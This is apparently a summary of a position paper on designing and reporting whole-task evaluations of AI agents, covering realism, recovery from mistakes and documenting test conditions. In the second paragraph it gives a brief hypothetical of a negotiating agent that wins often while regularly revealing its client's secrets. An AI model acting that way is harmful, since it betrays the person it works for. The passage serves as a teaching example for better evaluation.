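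Whole-task tests are also hard to design, because testers must decide how realistic to make them. Realistic environments are expensive and hard to control, while simplified ones may reward behavior that works only in the simulation. Xuan and colleagues think no single compromise suits every test. They want testers to state which conditions of real use a test reproduces, which it leaves out, and what conclusions the result can support.

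They also found that interactive benchmarks mostly score final success and rarely score whether a system can recover from a mistake, though they reviewed only a selection of benchmarks. They recommend reporting the outcome, the process and any risks separately. For example, two negotiators may win equally often while one of them regularly reveals its client's secrets. Their paper is a position paper, so they don't test whether evaluations that follow their advice predict behaviour better.

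A test's results depend on the information and tools the system has, what it may do, how other agents behave, when the test stops, and what carries over from one attempt to the next. An evaluation report should describe these conditions, many of which affect which abilities the test takes for granted. It should also state which abilities count as part of the target, which ones the tester assumed every system had, and what evidence supports that assumption. If the tester calculated any result from separate scores, the report should include at least one measurement of the combined task.

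The tester could report that System A won 45% of games with the full contract and 90% with an accurate summary, and that it read the contract correctly half the time. The tester would also state that remembering earlier offers counted as part of negotiation, that every system had passed a separate test of the reply format, and that all the opponents were copies of one model. The report would include the length of the longest contract tested, so that readers with longer contracts would know the 45% might not apply to them.
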